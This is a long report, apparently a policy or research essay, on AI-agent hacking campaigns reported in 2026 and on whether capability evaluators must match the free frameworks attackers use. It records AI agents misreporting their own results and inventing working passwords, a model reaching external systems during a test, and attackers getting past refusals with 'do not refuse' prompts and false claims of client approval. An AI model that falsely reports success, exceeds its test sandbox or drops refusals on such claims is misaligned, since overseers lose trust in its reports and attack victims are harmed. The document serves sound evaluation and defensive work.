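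The FBI's 5 December notice draws on reports to the bureau and its own investigations. It describes AI-driven campaigns that have targeted government and law enforcement, among others, since at least October. According to the FBI, these attacks stand out because the software makes decisions quickly, changes a failed request almost at once and reuses any password it finds. The attacks often chain several small misconfigurations, each of which might look harmless, to gain administrative control.

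The security company CrowdStrike described the largest single ARTEX campaign on 29 October, and Trent (2026) summarises its findings in *ARTEX at Scale*. VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China and active since 2021, used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. A person directed a hierarchy of agents that shared what they found and changed course when something blocked them. Trent doesn't say how many of the organisations the group broke into.

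In one intrusion, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone, 28 times the 50-million-token limit in AISI's larger tests. Much of the total was probably the same material sent to the model again at every step, and a live network takes longer to explore than a test machine. Even so, the attacker used far more compute on one target than evaluators usually allow for one task.

Some attackers don't pay for the compute they use. Sabin reports Amazon's finding that attackers used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then ran further attacks using the stolen access. The developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack also reported attacks involving ARTEX in November. A cap on cost per task, such as the $0.75 cap in Dhakal and colleagues' tests, is a sensible way to keep a comparison fair, but it is a poor guide to the limits on an attacker spending someone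 else's money.

Google's reports give some idea of how quickly the frameworks spread. In September 2026, the company wrote that the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising defenders on highly automated intrusions with such frameworks. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Sabin notes that Google also described an intrusion in the US aerospace sector in which the attackers used Cairn. The tone may have changed partly because investigators now knew what to look for.

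### Attacks without a hacking framework

Other attackers got similar results without downloading a hacking framework. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions. Digital Forensics Magazine's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the group combined Claude Code, a general coding agent, with MCP tools and open-source hacking programs. The group built this harness itself, well before ARTEX existed.

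Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. This is the main reason to be cautious about break-ins recorded only in an agent's log, including many in the Cairn records. Newer models may make such false claims less often, but attackers often use cheaper models.

Google investigated another home-made system. CyberInsider describes an intrusion in the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Reuters mentions a case from August in which Russian-speaking extortionists broke into seven organisations with Cursor,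 a commercial coding tool.

In a larger set of cases, people made the first break-in themselves. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report for Unit 42 on campaigns in which agents used standard tools across several kinds of system. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, puts the number of these campaigns at more than ten between July and September. In each, the attackers first exploited a web application to plant a web shell, then handed over to an agent. A web shell is a small program that lets attackers run commands through the website.

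One of these agents was active for 140 minutes across two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds when a person was in control. A mean and a median aren't directly comparable, but the agent seems to have worked at least twice as fast as a person while it was active. That is a smaller advantage than "machine speed" suggests. The bigger gain is probably that an agent can run without breaks and an attacker can start more of them. A different campaign ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days.

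Unit 42 also documented an attacker with a much lower success rate. The attacker ran DeepSeek in Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and sent it orders through Telegram. The agent looked for targets, found exploit tools and started attacks without further help. When an exploit failed, it searched for other known flaws. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, using both automated and manual work, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

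That is a rate of about 0.7%. If each attempt had cost $4.17, as in the campaign against online shops, each confirmed success would have cost about $640. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* attributes the confirmed impact to manual exploitation, so the agent may not have broken into anything by itself. Unit 42 may have missed some successes, but it had unusually good evidence. It explains that the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the attacker's tools, target lists and session logs.

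### Which models attackers chose

Attackers mostly used the frameworks with cheap Chinese models. In Unit 42's Cairn case, 13 operations ran on GLM 5.2, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on DeepSeek V4 Pro. VAPOR PANDA's campaign mainly used DeepSeek, but also used an unidentified commercial model. The FBI likewise found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on attacker-controlled ARTEX consoles.

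The Hermes operator had tried a wider range of models. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* lists tests of Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The operator used Claude Code only slightly, with ten interactions in three sessions, mostly to check connections. The operator had switched off logging in Codex, so nobody knows how much Codex contributed.

In the campaign against online shops, the agents seemed to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is a harness that users can set up to run other companies' models, so its use doesn't show that a Claude model did any of the hacking.

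Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused the spies' requests. Cairn's standard instructions already tell the model not to refuse, and the spies added false claims that their clients had approved the work. An attacker who can get the same help from a cheaper model has little reason to spend time getting around a better model's safeguards. This could change if the gap in ability becomes large enough, or if attackers can use the better model for free through stolen accounts.

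These results are not a fair way to rank the models. The attackers Unit 42 described appear to have switched to V4 Pro for targets that Flash had failed to break into, so Pro got the harder ones. If Flash broke into four of eight easy targets and Pro into one of four hard ones, Flash's success rate would be twice Pro's even if Pro were the stronger model.

The cases also over-represent some models. A company that runs its own model can close an attacker's account and may never publish the case. Nobody can cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and outsiders may never see that use unless the attacker leaves a panel exposed. The cases are strong evidence that cheap Chinese models are good enough for real intrusions, but weaker evidence of how often attackers use other models.

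### What the frameworks contributed

The table compares the cases where something is known about both the software and the people. The results come from different kinds of evidence, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses.

| Case | Harness | Reported result | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops | Cairn | More than 100 companies breached, over 1,200 sites tried | Selected targets, short instructions on tactics |
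| Espionage seen by Unit 42 | Modified Cairn | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations | Targets, goals, some passwords, extra attack knowledge |
| VAPOR PANDA | ARTEX | More than 200 organisations targeted | Direction of the agents |
| Espionage disclosed by Anthropic | Claude Code with other tools | A few of about 30 organisations breached | Targets and key decisions |
| Web-shell campaigns | Various agents | More than ten campaigns | The first break-in |
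| Telegram operator | Hermes | 3 confirmed successes, over 460 targets tried | Orders and manual exploitation |

None of these cases has a control, so nobody knows how many of the 1,200 shops the same attacker would have broken into with the same models in a plain agent. Anthropic's case proves that attackers don't need a free hacking framework, but it doesn't show that the frameworks are useless, because a state-sponsored group has the resources to build its own harness and many criminals would rather download one.

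The frameworks help attackers most clearly by organising the work of many agents. Cairn and ARTEX let one person give many agents a goal and leave them running for hours. Zorz observes that an operator's working hours used to limit how many targets they could attack at once. An attacker could also run many copies of a general coding agent, but would have to write the software that hands out targets and collects results. That is a small job for a programmer, and a coding agent could probably do most of it, so the frameworks may save attackers days of work rather than let them do something they otherwise couldn't.

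The free frameworks may contribute less hacking knowledge than their reputation suggests. Snorre describes Cairn as a general problem-solving engine, and its author told followers on X that it wasn't designed for hacking. The spies in Unit 42's case ran a modified copy of Cairn with a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. An evaluator who tested GLM 5.2 in the public version would therefore have tested a weaker system than the attackers used. The added skills could matter a great deal, as the knowledge base did in Yu and colleagues' tests.

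Investigators disagree about how sophisticated the attacks were. Unit 42 found familiar flaws, such as weak passwords and old, publicly known vulnerabilities, and concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. Snorre was more impressed. In one case from the campaign against shops, the agents found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched for related systems and located a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported exploiting a subtle flaw in it. Both views can be right, since a campaign with more than a hundred successes can include a few clever attacks and many easy ones, and the easy ones seem to account for most of the harm so far.

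The evidence on attackers' skill is also mixed. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, but the best-documented operators don't look like beginners. VAPOR PANDA had five years of experience, and the spies knew how to extend Cairn. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that attackers who used AI for the same purpose varied widely in sophistication, depending on what they already knew. After analysing 832 accounts, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic question whether technical sophistication or a wide range of techniques still indicates how dangerous an attacker is. Software can now supply both, so investigators may find it harder to recognise a novice from the traces of an attack.

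People still decide whom to attack in nearly all of these cases, though sometimes they only set the criteria and software picks the specific targets. The attacker who went after online shops seems to have automated much of the process of supplying targets to the agents, and Hermes searched for targets itself.

The agents also leave conspicuous traces. The FBI describes bursts of traffic that can set off alarms, and some ARTEX attacks include the word "artex" in the information they send to a website. Unit 42 found scripts with section headings and notes on the agent's reasoning, which a human intruder would seldom write. In the activity that the FBI describes, security software on individual machines blocked attempts to move on to the servers that control a Windows network. VAPOR PANDA's agents deliberately avoided machines with this kind of protection.

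John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that the noise may not matter to criminals, who only need to steal something valuable before anybody stops them. It should matter more to a spy who wants to remain unnoticed for months. A CTF usually has no defender, so setting off alarms doesn't lower an agent's score. The score may therefore overstate what the model could do against a well-defended network, but still be a fair guide to how it would do against the many organisations where nobody responds within three hours.

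## What do the rules ask of evaluators, and what do evaluators run?

The clearest written duty to test a model as hard as attackers would comes from the European Union. Its AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes how companies can meet them. Appendix 3.2 of the code's safety and security chapter covers elicitation.

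### The elicitation duty in the EU code

Companies that sign the code promise to test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", and also the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by doing badly on purpose. The appendix lists several such techniques, including changes to scaffolding, tools, rate limits and test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task), as well as fine-tuning and better prompts. It also sets two minimum requirements:

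- Testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".
- Testers must "match the expected use context", for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolding or tools. The company has to consider the systems it plans to build around the model. It also has to consider systems that people already use with similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own.

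Under Appendix 3.4, testers should get enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. This matters for hacking tests because a refusal can look like a lack of skill, as it did for Claude Code and MAPTA in Lin and colleagues' trial.

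Companies must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition for the second exemption is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks. A weak harness could make that condition too easy to meet. If both models fail the same tasks because the harness cuts off their tool output, the new model will look no more capable, even if it would do better than the earlier one in a better harness. The company must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

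### Who has to follow it

Signing the code is voluntary. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose advanced models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For those that do sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

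The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

DeepSeek and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, are not on the list of signatories, although attackers used their models in most of the 2026 intrusions where investigators could identify a model. The Act would still apply to either company if it provided a systemic-risk model in the EU, but neither has promised to follow the wording of Appendix 3.2. Both companies release open-weight models, which UK AISI points out can't be withdrawn after release.

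### Does "match" include public hacking frameworks?

The code doesn't name any hacking framework or require testers to run one. Its rule on misuse concerns how much attackers can get out of a model, so a company with a better private harness can comply without using ARTEX. But a company probably can't comply if its harness gets less out of the model than free software does.

The code's definition of cyber offence supports this reading because it covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", as well as automating and scaling up attacks. A company applying this definition would have to consider attackers with little skill who download whatever is available.

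A company may be able to avoid this conclusion because the duty covers only "relevant" attackers, and each company writes its own risk scenarios. If its scenarios included only people who ask a chatbot for advice, a harness with no tools might match them. The FBI's November notice makes that choice hard to defend because it lists leading commercial models among those that work with ARTEX.

Running the public version of a framework may not be enough either. The spies in Unit 42's case had added skills to Cairn, and VAPOR PANDA's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens to plan one intrusion. The appendix lists test-time compute among the things to adapt. A test with public Cairn and a limit of 2.5 million tokens wouldn't match either group, but it might match a less experienced criminal with a small budget.

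The rule on expected use points to public frameworks more directly, because it mentions systems "currently used for similar models". It was probably written with ordinary products in mind, since misuse has its own rule. But penetration testing is also a legitimate use, and a company that lets customers use its model for it would have trouble arguing that a framework such as PentAGI falls outside the expected use.

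A safety margin can partly substitute for a stronger harness. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must leave a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must allow for under-elicitation. If a company would add safeguards at a true score of 50%, and thinks its harness could miss as much as 15 points, it could add them once the measured score reaches 35%. But the company needs some evidence for the 15 points, and the most obvious way to get it is to try a better harness.

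### Company frameworks

Anthropic once had a rule very similar to the EU's. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an earlier version specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced these figures with more general requirements, including one to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries".

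That requirement no longer appears in the policy's main text. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no rule about a test's harness, tools or budget, and doesn't require testers to match attackers' resources. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and instead promises regular risk reports that present its evidence and reasoning.

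Anthropic still has obligations on cyber testing because it signed the EU code. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which assesses cyber offence in tiers. The scaling policy remains the company's voluntary account of best practice, so it doesn't cover everything Anthropic must do.

A rule doesn't guarantee good elicitation. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps.

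OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU code and its framework under a Californian law. In it, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because better scaffolding and techniques could reveal more capability. OpenAI's older internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has nearly the same wording, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

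This seems right, but it makes a low score hard to use. OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A score that is only a lower bound can't rule this out unless the tester has some idea of how much a better harness would add. OpenAI responds by adding safety margins, seeking other evidence such as expert testing, and sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't show otherwise.

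In 2026, after test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below critical.

OpenAI's risk analysis doesn't specify a harness, but testers can't check for tier 2 or 3 of its cyber risks without one that lets the model run a whole operation. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, so that small organisations can attack more of them. Tier 3 includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

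Google DeepMind is also one of twelve companies with a published safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Because Google signed the EU code, the duty to match relevant attackers applies to its systemic-risk models regardless of the policy's wording.

### Guidance from METR and the institutes

METR argued in its 2024 guidelines that testers should try hard to draw out a model's abilities, because even when nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, it is difficult to set an upper limit on what "clever prompting and tooling" might achieve. If many people will have access to the model, testers should consider that some users will try many approaches. METR also saw a benefit for outside evaluators, since active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to get away with adjusting a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping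 most of its ability.

METR later published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code and is written as if by an imaginary developer. METR doesn't consider the draft to be state of the art, so a company that copied it might still fall short of the code.

UK AISI likewise warns that without elicitation experiments, testers may underestimate what "skilled or malicious users" could do. It runs such experiments on cyber risks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. These are the institute's own priorities and don't bind companies.

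| Document | Elicitation effort | Attackers' resources | Harness and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.2 | At least state of the art | Match relevant misuse actors | Match the expected use |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.4 | No specific rule | No rule for tests | No rule |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Treats one-time results as a lower bound | Not specified in its risk analysis | Highest cyber tier mentions a "tool-augmented model" |
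| METR's 2024 guidelines | Active effort | Users may try many approaches | No firm upper limit on what tooling could add |

### What developers and institutes disclose

Public descriptions of tests often leave out details that readers need to compare a result with the public baseline. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about models from 2025 with the EU code's requirement. One entry, apparently for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests. This is a good sign, but an outsider would also need to know the harness, the tools and the number of attempts to estimate whether PentestGPT or plain Codex would have done better with the same model.

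The kind of test can matter as much as the software. Sperisen and colleagues note that participants in RAND's earlier study, who used AI tools to attempt hacking challenges, almost never solved the harder ones. Their 2026 study compares AI agents with humans and reaches a much more worrying conclusion. The models had improved in the meantime, so the change of method can't explain the whole difference. But testing a novice who has to carry out a model's advice is different from testing an agent that can act for itself, and free frameworks have made the second kind of test easy to set up.

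### The government institutes' joint exercise

Seah and colleagues describe the set-up of a joint government testing exercise in unusual detail. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The AI Office also receives companies' safety reports under the EU code, so the exercise gives some idea of the methods one of the code's overseers has worked with.

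The testers ran two open-weight models, which they call Model E and Model F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode. They used a public version of Cybench, with its agents, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agent could use a shell, run Python and edit text. Each model made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers changed one setting at a time to see how much each affected the score.

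| Setting | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F hardly changed |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Without the Python tool, without the shell tools | No significant effect |

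None of the variations used a hacking framework or a tool server. However, CAISI's agents are free to download, so they are among the harnesses that set the public baseline. A company whose harness scored below CAISI's agents would be behind a free government tool as well as the hacking frameworks.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The alternative prompts lowered the InterCode scores to 62–63% for Model E and 51–56% for Model F. These drops weren't statistically significant in the overall analysis, but they go in the same direction as the effect of the security prompts in Dhakal and colleagues' Codex tests.

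Temperature had the clearest effect of the settings testers can control. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried about 142% more distinct tool inputs on InterCode, but many of them were apparently bad, and its average score fell by 39%. Model F ran with other settings that limited unusual outputs, which may be why temperature affected it less. A tester who used one high temperature for every model could therefore make Model E look worse for reasons unrelated to its hacking skill.

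Removing a tool had less effect because the models found ways around it. Without the shell, they ran shell commands from inside Python, and without the Python tool, they started Python from the shell. The testers had removed the tools from the agent's interface but not from the underlying computer, and the prompt still listed them. Seah and colleagues report that the workarounds increased token use 13-fold for Model E on InterCode and 120-fold for Model F. These multiples are hard to reconcile with other figures in the exercise, such as how often Model E used up its whole budget before the change, so only the direction is reliable. With a tighter token limit, removing the tools could have lowered the scores much more.

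### Broken tasks and missing internet access

Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than any of the settings. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 failures in 10 attempts. In another, the agents failed all 10 attempts after they couldn't download a file that opened in an ordinary browser.

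A rough calculation shows how much this could distort a comparison. If every attempt with a suspected fault had succeeded, the scores would have been about

$$56.5 + 0.40 \times 43.5 \approx 74\% \quad \text{for Model F}$$

$$67.5 + 0.13 \times 32.5 \approx 72\% \quad \text{for Model E.}$$

Model E's 11-point lead would have disappeared. This is an extreme case, since the models would surely have failed many of those attempts anyway, and a keyword search can produce false positives. But a better harness can't fix a task that is missing a necessary file, so evaluators need to check the tasks before they blame the model or spend time on a new planner.

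Evaluators have a reason to restrict internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Attackers' agents have no such restrictions. In the joint exercise, an automated scan found internet failures in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks. Putting local copies of the necessary files and documentation inside the test environment would avoid some of these failures without giving the model access to external systems.

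### Lessons from the joint exercise

Seah and colleagues draw three lessons. Testers should try different settings on a few representative tasks before the full test, because models respond differently. They should set the token limit above the point at which a comparable model stops improving. They should also make sure the agent has what it needs to complete every task, and consider leaving out results from tasks that turn out to be faulty.

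Reading the transcripts also helps, because a table of scores would record different kinds of failure in the same way. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs under the standard prompt, while Model E did so in under 10% but often repeated itself. Model F also tried to use a tool that didn't exist at least once in 33% of its attempts. A higher token limit doesn't help an agent that gives up, but a harness that starts a new attempt might.

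The exercise can't show that the choice of harness is unimportant. It was designed to improve testing methods rather than measure the models' full capabilities, and it involved only small changes to one plain agent. The gap between Codex and a bare shell on the XBOW tasks suggests that replacing the whole harness can have a much larger effect. The two open-weight models may also respond differently to harness changes than stronger commercial models do.

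### Palisade's crowdsourced elicitation

Palisade Research instead let outsiders compete to get the best results. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that evaluators often underestimate models because one team has limited time and ideas. They cite an earlier set of hacking tests in which the success rate on one type of memory flaw rose from 5% to 100% after Google's Project Zero made fairly simple changes to the agent. On InterCode, the best reported rate had been 40% before a Palisade team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. That is well above the joint exercise's 57–68%, though the models differed and the two teams may have scored repeated attempts differently.

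Palisade and the training platform Hack The Box held the first contest, AI vs. Humans, over 48 hours in March 2025. It had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, all of which players could solve on their own computers, and a prize pool of $7,500. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of these were AI teams, which ran seven agents between them:

| Agent | Development | Solved, of 20 | Overall rank |
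|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Off the shelf, with a prompt for CTFs | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | — | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours, based on existing agents | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | — | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | — | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | An agent from Palisade's earlier research | 14 | 66 |

Palisade used React&Plan to set the difficulty of the challenges and expected it to solve about half of them. React&Plan solved 70%, and the best agents solved 95%. Relying only on React&Plan would have made Palisade's result 25 points too low.

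Trying a second plain agent would have been enough to discover this without a crowd, since Palisade's own team solved 19 challenges with an ordinary Claude Code and a suitable prompt. CAI, which took about 500 hours to develop, was only faster. The contest can't show whether CAI was also more capable, because neither agent had more than one challenge left to solve.

The second contest, Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse, is better evidence for inviting outsiders. It had a wider range of challenges, and CAI solved 20 of 62 despite stopping after three hours. Palisade's Claude Code solved 5, its version of the coding agent Aider solved 3, and React&Plan solved 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's harness couldn't interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Without CAI, the best AI result would have been 8% instead of 32%, mostly because the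 harness lacked this feature.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report 30 of 77 flags for CAI in the same contest. They seem to count individual flags, while Petrov and Volkov count complete challenges. The same run can score 39% or 32% without any change to the model or harness.

Petrov and Volkov consider the $7,500 pool cheap for what it revealed. The figure leaves out most of the labour, since CAI won only $750 and its developers had already spent far more on the software. The prizes also attracted few professionals. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking AI, three research groups and two leading AI companies. One research group and one AI company accepted. CAI's developers were the only startup to take part, and they came without a personal invitation.

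Only two AI teams entered the second contest, so its best result is a weak estimate of what the public could have achieved. The teams could also choose their own models, so the best result reflects the strongest combination of model and harness, whereas the public baseline applies to one particular model. To measure that baseline, the organisers would have to fix the model, the budget and the number of attempts, then let the teams compete with different free harnesses.

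A public contest would be fairly easy to run on a model that has already been released. For an unreleased one, the developer would have to give outsiders access before it knew how dangerous the model was. The EU code already allows for contests after release, since its measures for monitoring a model on the market include bug bounties and community-driven evaluations. Before release, a smaller contest among vetted teams might be more realistic, though it would lose some of the variety that makes a public contest useful.

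## Must evaluators at least match what attackers can download?

The EU code tells companies to match relevant attackers, but free software also affects how to read results from evaluators who haven't signed it, because developers use low scores to argue that a model is safe. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument, in which the developer concludes that a model is safe because it can't do a certain harmful thing, "even absent any safeguards". They wrote out such an argument for hacking as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

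### The argument in four premises

1. A claim that a model is safe concerns what people could do with it.
2. People can download the free frameworks and connect them to the model.
3. A free framework may get more out of the model than the evaluator's own harness does.
4. Taking the frameworks into account costs little compared with the harm of missing a dangerous ability.

If these hold, a test that falls below the public baseline can't support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

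To put this more exactly, let *T* be the threshold at which a developer would add safeguards, and *S* the evaluator's score. A score below *T* isn't enough. If *g* is the most that a better free harness could add, the evaluator needs

$$S + g < T.$$

Most of the practical disagreement is about how an evaluator could know *g*.

The conclusion is fairly narrow. A low score in a weak harness doesn't show that the model is dangerous, only that nobody knows yet.

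### Safeguards and unskilled users

Premise 1 describes how developers already use test results. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often assume that a model probably can't cause harm through a capability it didn't show in tests.

A company that hosts its own model could object that its users only get the model with safeguards, such as refusal training, misuse monitoring and account bans. Goemans and colleagues treat this as a separate argument, called control, that the system can't do the harmful thing given the safeguards around it. A developer that relies on control has to test the safeguards, and a low hacking score matters less. But it still needs a good estimate of the model's hacking ability so it can decide how strong the safeguards should be, since a company that believes its model can barely hack may do little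 monitoring.

Refusals during a test give particularly little reassurance. Some models that refused in other harnesses did not refuse in ARTEMIS. METR classifies refusals as "spurious" failures, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them, and advises evaluators to fix such failures or count the runs as successes.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model or ban its users, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that the safety case for such a model may need more foresight. The argument for matching free tools is therefore strongest for open-weight models. It also applies to hosted models, but a developer with well-tested safeguards has more room for error.

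Premise 2 is hard to dispute after the intrusions of 2026. One objection is that people who can download a framework may not be able to use it well. Goemans and colleagues accept that limited elicitation may be enough when the threat is an unsophisticated attacker, and that only more capable attackers call for thorough elicitation.

Free frameworks have weakened this distinction, which was sensible in 2024. Goemans and colleagues wanted evaluators to test separately for an attacker with the technical skills to build an agent that is more capable than the attacker would be when chatting with the model. People without those skills can now download an agent that others have built, so even a test that represents a beginner should probably include a competent agent.

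### Plain agents and private harnesses

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from plain agents. On the XBOW tasks, two passes of ordinary Codex solved as many targets as specialised frameworks. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a reference harness for autonomous penetration testing, cites a similar finding that a minimal harness with a leading model performed competitively in software engineering. An evaluator might conclude that it can ignore the hacking frameworks.

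That may be right for some models, but it wouldn't refute the argument. Codex is free to download, so its score counts towards the public baseline. An evaluator who tests in a good plain agent may already have reached that baseline, while one who uses a bare shell could be more than 20 points below it. Ignoring the frameworks is riskier with smaller models. *Cochise* cites earlier work in which smaller models did better on tasks involving several machines when the harness had an explicit layer of abstraction, so that the model didn't have to handle every low-level detail.

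A large developer could also reply that its private harness is already better than any free one. METR provides some baseline agents in its guidelines but assumes that AI companies will have significantly better ones, with more advanced browsing, better handling of long contexts and more compute for each action.

This may well be true of some companies, but a harness can be strong overall and still lack an important feature, as Palisade's did when it couldn't interact with external machines. A missing tool may also matter little if the agent can work around it, as the agents did in the government institutes' joint exercise. A developer therefore has to run both harnesses with the same model on at least some of the same tasks, because comparing lists of features isn't enough.

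### What it costs to include the frameworks

The tokens are cheap. Dhakal and colleagues paid about $70 to run GPT-5.5 in Codex once through all 104 XBOW tasks. Long runs cost more, but none of AISI's runs capped at 50 million tokens reached $60. Those runs averaged about $10, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per harness.

Staff time is probably the larger expense. Staff have to connect each framework to the tasks, repair what breaks and read the transcripts. A score from an installation as incomplete as Debatty's copy of HexStrike would reflect the installation as much as the model.

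Suppose, with invented figures, that adding a framework costs $50,000 and has a 2% chance of revealing a dangerous ability the evaluator would otherwise miss. The expected cost of finding one such ability is then $50,000 / 0.02 = $2.5 million. For a leading model that millions of people will use, the harm from a missed ability could easily be larger. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone transfers over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers. For a small academic team testing a weak model, the same $50,000 might be a waste.

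The calculation gets worse with every framework, and there are far too many to run them all. In its guidelines, METR reasonably advises evaluators who have several versions of a harness to either run them all and use the best result, or run a selection and justify why they expect it to include the best. They could select the versions that did best on a relevant benchmark, for example. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching leaderboards and sites such as GitHub to see which improvements people are applying to similar models. Two or three well-chosen harnesses may therefore be enough.

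Running more harnesses also inflates the best score, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose eight harnesses are equally good and each has a 50% chance of solving any of 40 tasks. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the highest will average around 61%. An evaluator who adds safeguards when the best score reaches 60% would often add them because of noise. Running the winning harness again and reporting only the new result removes this bias. An attacker does benefit from lucky runs, but pass@*k* measures that better because it makes the number of attempts explicit.

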